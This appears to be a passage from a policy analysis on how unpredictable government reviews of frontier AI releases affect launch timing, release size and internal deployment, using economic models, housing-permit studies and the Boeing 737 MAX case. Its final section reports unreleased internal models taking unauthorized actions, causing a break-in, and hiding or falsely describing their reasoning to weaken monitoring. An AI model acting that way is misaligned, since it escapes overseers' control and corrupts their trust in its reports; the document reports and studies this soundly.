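A review of a few weeks is a short lag, so this exception probably has little effect on launches, but it could matter more for training. A developer that starts training a model for release next year can't know what the market or the rules will be by then, but it can still abandon the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Uncertain reviews might therefore delay some launches but do little to slow training.

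### Evidence from investment, tariffs and taxes

Most of the evidence concerns policy uncertainty. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from how often newspapers write about policy uncertainty, and checked it against human readings of 12,000 articles. The US index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the 9/11 attacks, the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the 2011 fight over the debt ceiling. In their statistical model of the American economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 is followed by falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment.

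Bad economic times can raise the index and lower investment together, so the national figures don't prove that one causes the other. Baker and colleagues therefore also compared companies, and found that those more dependent on government purchases cut investment and hiring more when the index rose. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, this held even after controlling for the stock market's expected volatility, which suggests that the companies were responding to policy in particular. But they were worried about losing the government as a customer, while an AI developer mainly worries about it as a reviewer, so the size of the developer's response could be quite different.

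Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared a news-based index of policy uncertainty with the capital spending of individual companies. A doubling of policy uncertainty was associated with a fall of about 8.7% in the average company's quarterly investment rate. The fall was larger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as real options theory predicts. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that uncertainty also discouraged takeovers, especially those that were harder to reverse. These findings support the theory but don't rule out other explanations, since a general slump might also reduce hard-to-reverse investments the most.

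A change in trade policy provides a cleaner test, because it removed a threat while leaving the tariffs that companies paid almost unchanged. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the US Congress could revoke China's normal tariff rates every year, and Chinese exporters would then have faced far higher ones. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that the smaller risk of a trade war can account for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. It also estimates that American consumers benefited as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

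This is good evidence that a credible promise about future policy can change what companies do. However, tariffs were much more likely to rise than to fall, so removing the threat lowered the average tariff exporters expected as well as the uncertainty around it. A cap on review times would likewise reduce both the expected wait and the uncertainty, because it would remove the longest reviews. It might be hard to tell whether developers had responded to a more predictable review or to a shorter one.

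Policy uncertainty can also make companies act sooner. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, pointed out that tax rules tend to stay the same for years and then change sharply. In their model, companies may invest sooner when such a change becomes more likely, for instance to claim a tax credit before the government abolishes it.

A developer that expects tougher reviews has a similar reason to hurry. Suppose launch preparations still cost $100 million and a launch today is worth $120 million for certain. There is an even chance that a stricter rule next month will cut the value of any later launch to $60 million, but models already released are exempt. Launching now is worth $20 million. Waiting gives the developer an even chance of the same $20 million gain, which is worth only $9 million after a one-tenth reduction for the month's delay. The possible drop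 in value is as large as in the original example, but here the developer can avoid it by launching now.

Whether policy uncertainty delays or hastens a launch may depend on whether a new rule would apply to models already released. The withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that American developers can't count on an exemption for those models. If they could, doubts about whether Executive Order 14409 will stay voluntary would give them a reason to release early, possibly with less testing.

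### Why software releases are different

None of these studies covers releases of AI models, and their estimates probably overstate how long a developer would wait. A factory has little use beyond its original purpose, whereas a software company can often start small, change the product after launch, or withdraw it and bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Being able to recover some of the money makes committing early less risky, which weakens the case for waiting. If the developer in the launch example could get back $80 million of its $100 million after bad news, committing now would be worth $30 million instead of $20 million. Waiting would still be worth $36 million, so it would be the better choice as long as the developer could recover less than $92 million.

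Starting with a limited release can be better than waiting. Suppose the developer could begin with one that cost $4 million, counted towards the $100 million, and avoided any loss from the month's delay. It would spend the other $96 million only if reviews turned out short. This plan would be worth $38 million, more than either waiting or committing everything now. A first stage that cost more than $8 million would be worse than waiting. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 had some of these advantages, since selected customers could use the model while the public launch was on hold.

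Some parts of a release remain hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't retrieve the copies. Customers who have built products on a model may not come back after it disappears for three weeks. Long contracts for data centres are closer to the investments that Gulen and Ion studied. The developer has already paid for training by the time of a review and can't recover that money by waiting, so the cost of training shouldn't affect when it launches the model.

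A release that a developer can easily reverse may still do permanent harm to other people. If someone uses a model to steal medical records, withdrawing the model won't make the records private again. A developer that can easily withdraw a model and doesn't have to pay for such harm has less reason to wait for a review than the public would want.

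## Whether an unpredictable delay costs more than a fixed one

The case for promising developers a timetable assumes that unpredictability itself harms them, apart from the average wait. One way to test this is to compare a review that always takes 30 days with one that is equally likely to take 10 or 50, which also averages 30. Economists call the change from the first to the second a mean-preserving spread, because it makes both shorter and longer reviews possible without changing the average.

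Whether the spread hurts the developer depends on how the cost of delay grows. If every day costs the same, the chance of saving 20 days exactly offsets the chance of losing 20. If each further day costs more than the one before, the cost is convex, and a slow review loses the developer more than a fast one saves. If each further day costs less than the one before, the cost is concave, and the developer does better with the gamble. Jensen's inequality states this in general. For a random delay D and a convex cost C,

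E[C(D)] ≥ C(E[D])

where E stands for the average. For a concave cost, the inequality runs the other way.

### Why discounting favors a random date

Under the usual way of valuing future money, each additional year of delay costs less than the one before, so an unpredictable delay costs less on average than a fixed delay of the same expected length. At 10% interest, waiting a year for $100 costs $9.09 in today's money, and waiting a second year costs another $8.26. A payment of $100 in exactly ten years is worth $38.55 today, but an even chance of getting it in five or fifteen years is worth $43.02.

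A gamble of this kind, with a fixed prize and a random date, is called a time lottery. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) showed that the standard model implies people prefer the random date to a certain one, but almost all the subjects in their experiment violated this prediction. They credit the first discussion of time lotteries to Chesson and Viscusi (2003), who surveyed business owners and found that about a third preferred a certain date.

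*Time Lotteries*, a January 2018 working version of the paper, describes the experiment. Each of the 197 subjects answered five questions, such as whether to take $15 in two weeks or a gamble that paid $15 in one week with a 75% chance or in five weeks with a 25% chance. With delays of up to 12 weeks, subjects chose the less random date about 61% of the time, and only 3% always chose the more random one. With delays of up to five weeks, the figures were 48% and 10%. Subjects who disliked ordinary gambles over money also tended to dislike random dates.

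Disliking random dates need not be a mistake. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that a person can do so and still be consistent over time, meaning that postponing two payments equally never changes which one the person prefers.

A company has less reason than a person to dislike uncertainty about timing, since its shareholders can spread their money over many companies. A start-up that depends on a single model may be more cautious. Discounting makes little difference over a few weeks. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a $900 million payment with an even chance of arriving in 10 or 50 days is worth only about $12,000 more than one certain to arrive in 30. Other features of an AI release have much larger effects.

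### A model that earns $10 million a day

Suppose a new model is ready on day 0 and earns $10 million a day from its release until day 120, when a better one supersedes it. The figures are invented, but $10 million a day is plausible for a leading developer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary based on press reports, puts Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, or about $53 million a day from all its products.

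A fixed 30-day review leaves 90 days of sales, worth $900 million. A review with an even chance of taking 10 or 50 days leaves sales of either $1.1 billion or $700 million, which also average $900 million. The unpredictable delay costs the developer no more on average here, because each day of delay costs the same $10 million.

If reviews can outlast the model's useful life, the developer gains from unpredictability. A fixed 75-day delay leaves the model worth $450 million. An even chance of no delay or a 150-day delay leaves it worth either $1.2 billion or nothing, an average of $600 million. The model loses all its value by day 120, so the last 30 days of a 150-day review cost the developer nothing more.

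Now suppose that a rival will launch on day 40 and that whoever launches first earns an extra $300 million, perhaps from customers who rarely switch. With a fixed 30-day review, the developer launches first and earns the full amount. If the review is equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, the developer launches first only half the time, so the expected value of the extra earnings falls to $150 million. But a developer facing a fixed 45-day review is certain to launch second. It would be better off with a review equally likely to take 10 or 80 days, which has the same average and gives it a 50% chance of launching first.

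| Review duration | Average earnings without the rival | Average earnings with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $900m | $1,200m |
| 10 or 50 days | $900m | $1,050m |
| 45 days | $750m | $750m |
| 10 or 80 days | $750m | $900m |
| 75 days | $450m | $450m |
| 0 or 150 days | $600m | $750m |

The rival has this effect because the developer knows when the rival will launch. If the rival were equally likely to launch at any time in the next 80 days, each day of delay would reduce the developer's chance of being first by the same 1.25 percentage points. An even chance of a 10-day or 50-day delay would then give the developer the same chance of being first as a fixed 30-day delay.

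### Launch dates, computing capacity and contracts

So far, the developer has launched as soon as the review ended. If it has to commit to a date beforehand, it may not benefit from a quick review. Suppose there is no rival and the developer announces a launch on day 30. It still launches on day 30 if the review takes 10 days, but loses 20 days of sales if the review takes 50. It earns $800 million on average, $100 million less than if the review always took 30 days.

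The developer can avoid this loss by not announcing a date, but some events are hard to move. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI announced its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Altman was due to give the keynote at the company's annual developer conference.

A delay with a stated length may also be open-ended. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. A customer could safely plan to do without the model for six weeks, but could not count on having it after that.

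Computing capacity creates a similar problem if the developer has to book it in advance. Suppose the capacity to run the model costs $4 million a day and the developer must choose the starting date before the review begins. With a fixed 30-day review, it books from day 30 and wastes nothing. If the review is equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, it does best to book from day 10, since a day of lost sales costs more than a day of idle computers. If the review then takes 50 days, the developer pays $160 million for 40 days of unused capacity, so its average loss is $80 million. In practice, it could probably use some of that capacity to train other models. However, according to Augment, Anthropic warned investors that it might not stay profitable as its computing commitments came due.

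A contract that penalizes late delivery but pays no bonus for early delivery also makes a random delay more expensive than a fixed one. During the GPT-5.6 hold, a business customer might not have known when it would get the model, even with a general launch schedule. McNeal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

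If a company is short of cash, delay can also become more expensive the longer it lasts, because the company may have to borrow on worse terms or sell shares at a bad time. Investors may demand compensation for this risk before any review runs late. After the government's order against Anthropic in June, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying that investors had no reason to be surprised by the intervention. If investors agree with him, they may already pay less for the shares. But their concern covers bans as well as slow reviews, so a promised timetable would remove only part of it.

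### How variable reviews lengthen a queue

Variable review times can also increase the average delay when several developers depend on the same reviewers. Suppose one team reviews one model at a time, and models arrive at random, one every 40 days on average. If every review takes exactly 30 days, a model waits an average of 45 days for its review to begin. If reviews are equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, the average wait is 65 days. The developer then gets its result after an average of 95 days instead of 75, even though the average review still takes 30 days.

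The formula for the average wait, W, is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

where λ is the number of models arriving per day (here 1/40) and S is the length of a review in days. The average of S² is 900 when every review takes 30 days, but 1,300 when reviews take 10 or 50. Long reviews count for more because a new model is more likely to arrive during one, and then has longer to wait.

The formula assumes that models arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that the length of one review does not help predict the length of the next, and that the team reviews models in order of arrival. The team must also be able to review models faster, on average, than they arrive. In this example it is busy 75% of the time.

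Real submissions are unlikely to be this random. If a model arrived exactly every 40 days, models would never wait if every review took 30 days, but would wait about 12 days on average if reviews took either 10 or 50 days. If competing developers tend to submit at the same time, waits could be longer than the formula gives.

The result depends even more on the average length of a review. If paperwork at a busy team made every review take 32 days instead of 30, the average wait would rise from 45 days to 64, almost as much as it would if reviews varied between 10 and 50 days.

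The team could also shorten the average wait by predicting which reviews will be quick and doing those first. If it always knew in advance which models needed only 10 days, the average wait would fall from 65 days to about 46. Models with short reviews would wait about 19 days and those with long reviews about 74. Good forecasts can therefore remove most of the extra waiting on average, even when review times still vary widely, but developers whose models need long reviews would wait longer than before.

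### What housing permits show about length and uncertainty

Some landowners in Los Angeles obtain building permits and then sell the land with the permits attached, so property developers can pay to avoid a review. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) used property listings from 1995 to 2024 to measure how much more developers pay for such land. They compared price changes on plots that gained permits with those on plots that did not. Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot.

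Buyers pay part of that premium to save time. About 35% of projects on land without permits were finished within four years of the sale, and similar projects on land with permits were about 10 percentage points more likely to be finished by then. Soltas and Gruber estimate that, at a 10% discount rate, the faster and more certain completion would justify a premium of 27% or 45%, depending on which differences between projects they control for. They attribute the rest of the premium to the effort and expense of getting a permit, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out that waiting explains all of it.

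In Soltas and Gruber's model, an unpredictable wait costs slightly less than a fixed wait of the same average length, so the 50% is not an estimate of what unpredictable timing costs. The model assumes that developers are risk-neutral and that a permit has the same chance of arriving in each period. Waiting then adds r/q to the premium, where r is the interest rate per period and q is the chance that the permit arrives. The average wait is 1/q periods, so at 10% interest an average wait of three years adds 30%, while a wait of exactly three years would add 33%. The random wait adds less for the same reason that discounting favors a time lottery.

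Soltas and Gruber did examine one form of uncertainty, whether a permit reassures buyers about problems such as contaminated soil, wildfire or local opposition. By comparing areas with different levels of lead pollution, they estimated that this reassurance could explain up to 40% of the premium. But these are risks to the property's value, which a promised approval date would not remove.

Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, tried to separate how long approvals take from how much that time varies. They studied 2,677 apartment projects that received permits in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2022. Approval took 652 days on average. After they accounted for each project's size, type and required approvals, the remaining variation in approval time had a standard deviation of 378 days.

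They then simulated how many more homes developers would have completed by November 2022 under different approval times. Cutting only the expected approval times by 25% produced 10.3% more homes, while cutting only the unexplained variation by 25% produced 2.2% more. These figures count only projects that developers had already started.

Gabriel and Kung also compared the city's 15 council districts over time. They found that a 25% cut in average approval times was associated with 11.4% more project starts, and a 25% cut in the volatility of those times with 8.5% more. This is better evidence that developers dislike uncertainty, but other changes in a district could affect both approvals and building. The two effects are also hard to separate because Gabriel and Kung measured approval times on a logarithmic scale. Reducing the spread on that scale usually shortens the longest approvals by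 more days than it lengthens the shortest ones, so the average in days falls too. Some of the 8.5% increase therefore probably comes from shorter waits.

Their theory doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that developers are risk-averse and its approximation leaves out the small benefit that discounting gives to random dates. A sufficiently risk-averse developer would still prefer a fixed date, but a risk-neutral developer in the same model would slightly prefer a random one.

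The estimates have also changed between versions. The 2024 paper estimates that cutting both the length and the spread of approval times by 25% would increase housing production by 33.0%, including new projects. The housing advocacy group California YIMBY reports 24.6% in *So Many Forms, So Few Homes*, its summary of a later version.

These percentages don't apply to model releases, because apartment approvals take nearly two years on average, while the AI delays of 2026 mostly lasted weeks. They still suggest that regulators should measure the average review time and its spread separately.

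## Putting several advances into one large release

According to one argument, uncertain review times lead to larger releases, which are more dangerous than several small ones would have been. Each release needs its own review, and part of a review's cost is the same however much the developer has changed. Unpredictable review times add to that fixed cost because the developer loses money whenever it has to plan around them. The developer therefore submits less often and puts several advances into each release.

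Each step of this argument depends on conditions that may not hold. For instance, a longer review does not by itself give a developer a reason to make its releases larger.

### How often to release

Suppose a developer improves its model at a steady pace, and each day's progress earns $100,000 a day once customers have it. Each submission has a fixed cost F, in millions of dollars, for preparing evidence, answering testers' questions and getting ready for launch. If the developer releases a model every T days, the fixed cost comes to F/T per day. An improvement waits half the interval on average before the next release, so waiting costs another 0.05T per day:

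cost per day = F/T + 0.05T

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at T = √(20F). If F is $45 million, the best interval is 30 days and the cost is $3 million a day. If F is $180 million, the best interval is 60 days, so the fixed cost has to quadruple before the developer doubles the size of its releases. Factories use the same calculation to decide how much stock to order at a time.

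Suppose every release also needs a 30-day review, and the developer can submit its next model while the last one is still under review. Each day's progress then reaches customers 30 days later, whether the release is small or large. This adds $3 million a day to the cost at every value of T, so the developer still does best to release every 30 days, although its costs have doubled.

The length of a review does matter if reviews can't overlap. If a developer can have only one model under review at a time and each review takes 60 days, it can't release more often than once every 60 days. If the reviews took 20 days, the limit would make no difference, because the developer wouldn't want to submit again that soon.

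When reviews can't overlap, unpredictable review times also make releases larger by lengthening the average interval between submissions. Suppose reviews are equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, and the developer submits each model 30 days after the previous one or when the previous review ends, whichever is later. The interval is 30 days half the time and 50 days otherwise, or 40 days on average. If every review took 30 days, the interval would always be 30 days.

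When reviews can overlap, the same unpredictability can make releases smaller. A new model usually contains the improvements of the one before, so if one model is stuck in a 50-day review, its successor may clear first and deliver both sets of improvements. Submitting more often makes this more likely, so the best interval between submissions falls from 30 days to about 24. But this works only if the two reviews are largely independent. If the first is slow because of a serious fault, the second model probably has the same fault.

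Contingency costs are a more likely reason for bundling. In the earlier example of computing capacity booked too soon, an unpredictable review cost the developer $80 million on average. Adding that to a fixed cost of $45 million raises the best interval between releases from 30 days to 50. This assumes that a small release leaves as much capacity idle as a large one. If the developer instead books capacity in proportion to the size of the improvement, the idle capacity costs the same per day at every interval and, like a constant delay, doesn't affect which interval is best.

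| Review | Interval between releases |
|---|---|
| No delay, fixed cost of $45m | 30 days |
| No delay, fixed cost of $180m | 60 days |
| Always 30 days, reviews can overlap | 30 days |
| Always 60 days, reviews can't overlap | 60 days |
| 10 or 50 days, reviews can't overlap | About 40 days on average |
| 10 or 50 days, reviews can overlap | About 24 days |
| Unpredictable dates add $80m to each release | 50 days |

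The formula leaves out the risk that one faulty advance can delay the rest of the bundle. Suppose a developer has six advances, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a fault that takes 30 days to repair. If the developer can release them independently, each is three days late on average. If it combines them, there is a 47% chance that at least one has a fault, so all six are 14 days late on average. A developer that worries more about failing a review than about releasing on an awkward date may therefore prefer small releases.

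### Splitting an advance to avoid review

A rule that requires review only for large changes gives developers a reason to make small ones. Suppose officials review only releases that contain more than 15 days' progress, and an unreviewed release costs the developer $5 million instead of $45 million. The developer then does best to release every 10 days, at a cost of $1 million a day, and never has to submit anything. After a year, its model contains 365 days' progress that no outsider has checked. If officials instead counted all the progress since the last reviewed model, the second release would exceed the limit.

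California's law sets a threshold of this kind for a "substantially modified" model, and the EU code sets one for a change that undermines the original safety case. In both cases the developer makes the first judgement, and the size of a change can be very hard to measure. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives two results from METR's test of how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on tasks by itself: 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's shortcuts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer that wanted to call Sol a modest update could have cited the first figure.

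The label a developer gives a release can matter as much as measurements. Google initially called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" while offering it through its developer tools, and published few safety results. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that this suggested Google hadn't finished its safety testing. He said Google might instead have finished testing but now publish results only once a model was available to all its users. California's law has probably made the label less useful since then, because it requires the transparency report at limited release, whatever the developer calls it.

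### The Boeing 737 MAX

A well-documented example of a company playing down a change comes from aviation. Under the US Changed Product Rule, new aircraft designs have to meet the latest safety regulations, but a manufacturer that modifies an approved design can sometimes use older ones, and it doesn't have to reassess parts the modification doesn't affect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modification of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX had new engines, new wingtips and a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command.

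Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and pilots interact. Boeing had shown separately that each change complied with the regulations. The sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air were the same as on the previous model, so they fell outside the reassessment. Both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between those sensors and MCAS.

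Boeing also chose its description of MCAS with the review in mind. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes a 2013 company email warning that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan.

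A Boeing lawyer later told the committee in a letter that the staff had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied in its report that the letter left out the part about what to tell outsiders. Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, their senior member, Sam Graves, said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". His criticism applies more to the committee's conclusions than to the email.

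The email is good evidence that a company may make a change look smaller to get a lighter review, but weak evidence about uncertain review times. Boeing was worried about how much scrutiny and pilot training the change would require, and the email doesn't mention unpredictable dates. MCAS also became much more aggressive during development, so even a fair description from 2013 could have been misleading by 2017.

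An FAA advisory committee has proposed ways to make such changes harder to overlook. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends that anyone judging whether a change is significant consider all previous relevant changes to the baseline aircraft. The FAA's guidance already mentions previous changes, but the committee found the wording confusing. Under the proposal, the FAA would also compare the finished product with a reference design to decide whether an aircraft needs a completely new certificate. But definitions are hard to get right, and foreign regulators had warned that one of the committee's earlier drafts would probably lead to fewer changes counting as significant.

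Reviewers of frontier AI could similarly compare each new model with the last one they fully reviewed, however many updates came in between. They could also agree in advance on which changes a developer may make without another review, so that the developer has less reason to disguise them.

### Why a larger step might be less safe

The case for gradual release, which OpenAI has long called iterative deployment, is that people learn things from using a model that they can't learn from testing it. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, were bypassed soon after its launch. A developer that releases one advance at a time can trace a new fault more easily and has less to withdraw. Schools, employers and security teams also get more time to adjust to each new ability.

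Reviewers may also miss interactions when many changes arrive together. Six changes form 15 pairs, any of which could cause problems. Releasing the changes one at a time leaves the same total to review, but each release adds at most five new pairs, and users have already tried the earlier combinations.

Critics of gradual release object that the public discovers faults by being harmed by them, and that some harms are permanent. Frequent releases may also push rivals to hurry. Many small steps can add up to a dangerous model without any single step causing alarm, as in the example of the developer that releases every 10 days. And if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as designing a new biological weapon, the model gains that ability whether the advances come in one release or six. Bundling would at least delay public access to it, and the developer could use the delay for more testing.

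Small releases also leave reviewers less time for each one. A team with 120 working days a year can spend 30 days on each of four releases or 10 days on each of twelve. Twelve short reviews might find more faults if each change is simple, but they could easily miss a fault that takes three weeks to find.

There is little direct evidence on whether small releases are safer than large ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that "seemingly small changes" could affect a whole aircraft, including its crew, because small causes in a complex system can have large effects. That is a reason to review the whole system after a small change, but it doesn't show that small changes are safer than large ones, or that Boeing would have prevented the crashes by introducing the MAX's new features separately. Better evidence would come from comparing the number and severity of incidents after small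 and large AI releases with similar total gains in ability. The AI releases of 2026 are too few, and differ in too many other ways, for a reliable comparison.

### Google's four models and OpenAI's three

Google's releases in late 2026 look like evidence against the idea that uncertain reviews lead to bundling. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the testing firm's index of general ability. Carbon had been a much larger step, scoring 59 against 50 for Gemini 4 Argon, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

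Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reported that the US government and some trusted cyber defenders were testing Carbon before its wider launch. Google had announced Carbon on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) reported that it opened to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November, 13 days later. Argon had also taken 13 days to go from selected partners to general release, as had GPT-5.6 in the summer. This may be a coincidence. But if Google had come to expect a wait of about two weeks, the delay was close to constant, and in the batch-size model a constant delay gives no reason to release less often.

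OpenAI's summer release of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna is only an apparent exception, because the three models were versions of one generation at different prices, not successive advances saved up in the way the batch-size model describes. OpenAI released them together after the government's hold, but the hold didn't create the bundle, since the company had already previewed all three together. Quartz reported that officials were concerned about Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, among other things, yet the two cheaper models were delayed as well.

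Neither case settles the question, because nobody knows what the companies would have released under a more predictable review. Google might have released even more often, and OpenAI would probably have launched its three models together anyway. The cases were also months apart, and by the autumn developers had more experience of how American officials worked.

Companies choose the size of a release for many reasons, and some probably matter more than the review. In the batch-size model, a developer with a fixed cost of $45 million pays only about 8% more if it releases every 45 days instead of every 30. Even a modest advantage in marketing or computing costs could therefore outweigh the review's effect on its release schedule.

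Training schedules are one such reason. A large training run may produce several improvements at once, and the developer can't release half of them a month earlier. Computing capacity also matters. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's small Flash models take less computing capacity to modify than its larger Pro models, so several teams can try different approaches at once. Google had expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it still hadn't been released in early September. According to the Journal, Google had discarded some versions because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Google was therefore releasing small models faster than a large one for reasons that had little to do with government review.

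Marketing and competition can also determine when a developer releases a model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reported that OpenAI launched a new workplace agent, powered by GPT-5.6, on the same day as the models. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models that week. Faster technical progress also shortens the interval between releases. If each day's progress were worth $200,000 a day instead of $100,000, the modeled developer would release every 21 days instead of every 30, even if the review stayed the same.

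A better test would compare models that need a review with similar ones that don't, before and after a change in the rules. For example, the White House framework covers closed models but not open ones. If developers started leaving longer gaps between releases of closed models, while the gaps for open models stayed the same, the review would be a more likely cause than training schedules or competition.

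## Using a model internally while its release is held up

A developer that can't release a model yet can still use it. Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, usually begins well before release. Delaying the release therefore extends the period when only staff, and perhaps a few partners, have the model. If employees get a model on day 0 and the public launch slips from day 30 to day 50, they have it to themselves for 20 extra days, even though the company hasn't changed its plans.

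Holding up a model's release mechanically extends the time it is used only inside the company. The hold has a strategic effect only if it changes the developer's choices, by leading it to move more computing capacity to internal work or give up on release. A promised timetable would do little to reduce the mechanical effect unless it shortened the average review. A fixed 30-day hold keeps a model inside the company for as long, on average, as a hold with an equal chance of lasting 10 or 50 days.

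Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. On the company's own index of general ability, the average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 points after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. The difference roughly measures the mechanical effect of one 19-day withdrawal on the seven-month average. The export-control order that caused the withdrawal also barred foreign staff from using the model, so it restricted internal use in a way that an ordinary hold on release does not.

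### How scarce computing capacity changes the cost of a hold

Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day from customers. If the company has enough computing capacity for both customers and staff, staff will use the model just as much with or without a hold. Each day of the hold therefore costs $10 million, however valuable the internal work is, because the company would have benefited from that work anyway.

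If capacity is scarce, the chips set aside for customers become available for research during the hold. Suppose the extra research is worth $4 million a day. The cost of the hold then falls to $6 million a day. In general,

cost of a day's hold = R − [V(K) − V(K − s)]

where R is the daily revenue from customers, K is the company's total capacity, s is the part that customers would use, and V is the daily value of the internal work that a given capacity makes possible. The bracket contains only the extra work, so it is zero when the company has capacity to spare. If the extra work were worth more than $10 million a day, the company would rather keep the model to itself even if reviewers approved it instantly, and the review wouldn't be the reason.

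Internal use can also protect a developer from losses when review times are unpredictable. In the earlier example, a developer that booked computers too soon paid $4 million a day for them and lost $80 million on average because its review could take either 10 or 50 days. It would lose nothing if it could use those computers for research worth $4 million a day until the review ended.

The protection is weaker when research can't stop halfway. Suppose a project needs the spare chips for 30 days and is worth $120 million if finished but nothing otherwise. During a fixed 30-day hold, the developer finishes the project, which cuts the cost of the hold from $300 million to $180 million. If the hold is equally likely to last 10 or 50 days, the developer finishes only if it lasts 50, because if the model is cleared on day 10, launching it earns more than finishing the project. The average cost is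 then $240 million. A predictable hold makes internal use more attractive for this kind of work, so a promised timetable could lead to more internal use.

### When a developer might give up on release

A company that never releases a model avoids both the safety review and the work of a public launch. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists this work as including safeguards against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal checks and extra training for everyday tasks. A model used only to help with AI research doesn't need training in tasks such as designing slides.

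Suppose the developer must spend $300 million on this work before the review starts, and a better model will replace the current one on day 120. The table gives the developer's average gain from preparing a release, compared with never releasing the model. With scarce capacity, each day of public sales nets only $6 million, because serving customers displaces research worth $4 million.

| Review duration | Capacity to spare | Scarce capacity |
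|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | $600m | $240m |
| Always 75 days | $150m | −$30m |
| 10 or 140 days, equally likely | $250m | $30m |

The developer gives up on release only when capacity is scarce and the review always takes 75 days. An unpredictable review with the same average is worth attempting, since the developer might get 110 days of sales and can't lose more than its $300 million. In this example, the length of the delay discourages release, while uncertainty about that length encourages it. The uncertainty might be more expensive for a developer that also had to promise customers a release date.

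Patel expects companies to gain less from releasing their models and to risk more by doing so. They may think they will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling their present models, and they may fear a public or government backlash if each release threatens more jobs. If Patel is right, the gap between internal and public models could widen even if every review took only a day.

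### Dangers that a review at release misses

A reviewer who first sees a model shortly before its launch can't prevent harm that the model has already done inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) points out that outside researchers know least about systems that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal models can be set up differently from public versions, have privileged access to company systems and do high-stakes work. When a public model behaves badly, customers notice and the company often fixes it, but bad behavior by an internal model may go unnoticed.

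One danger is that a model takes actions nobody authorized. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examined whether a model might misuse powerful access within an organization on its own initiative. Mills (2026) has since reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face and some of the industry's other most serious incidents. Anthropic later extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it, which would make monitoring less reliable.

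Theft is a danger at any stage, because a thief who copies a model's weights can use it whether or not the company has released it. Contractors can also get access they shouldn't have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some used Mythos Preview without authorization for several weeks. It also reports that for eleven months Anthropic did not screen contractors' chats with the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. A review of only the public product could have missed this because the filters could have been working there.

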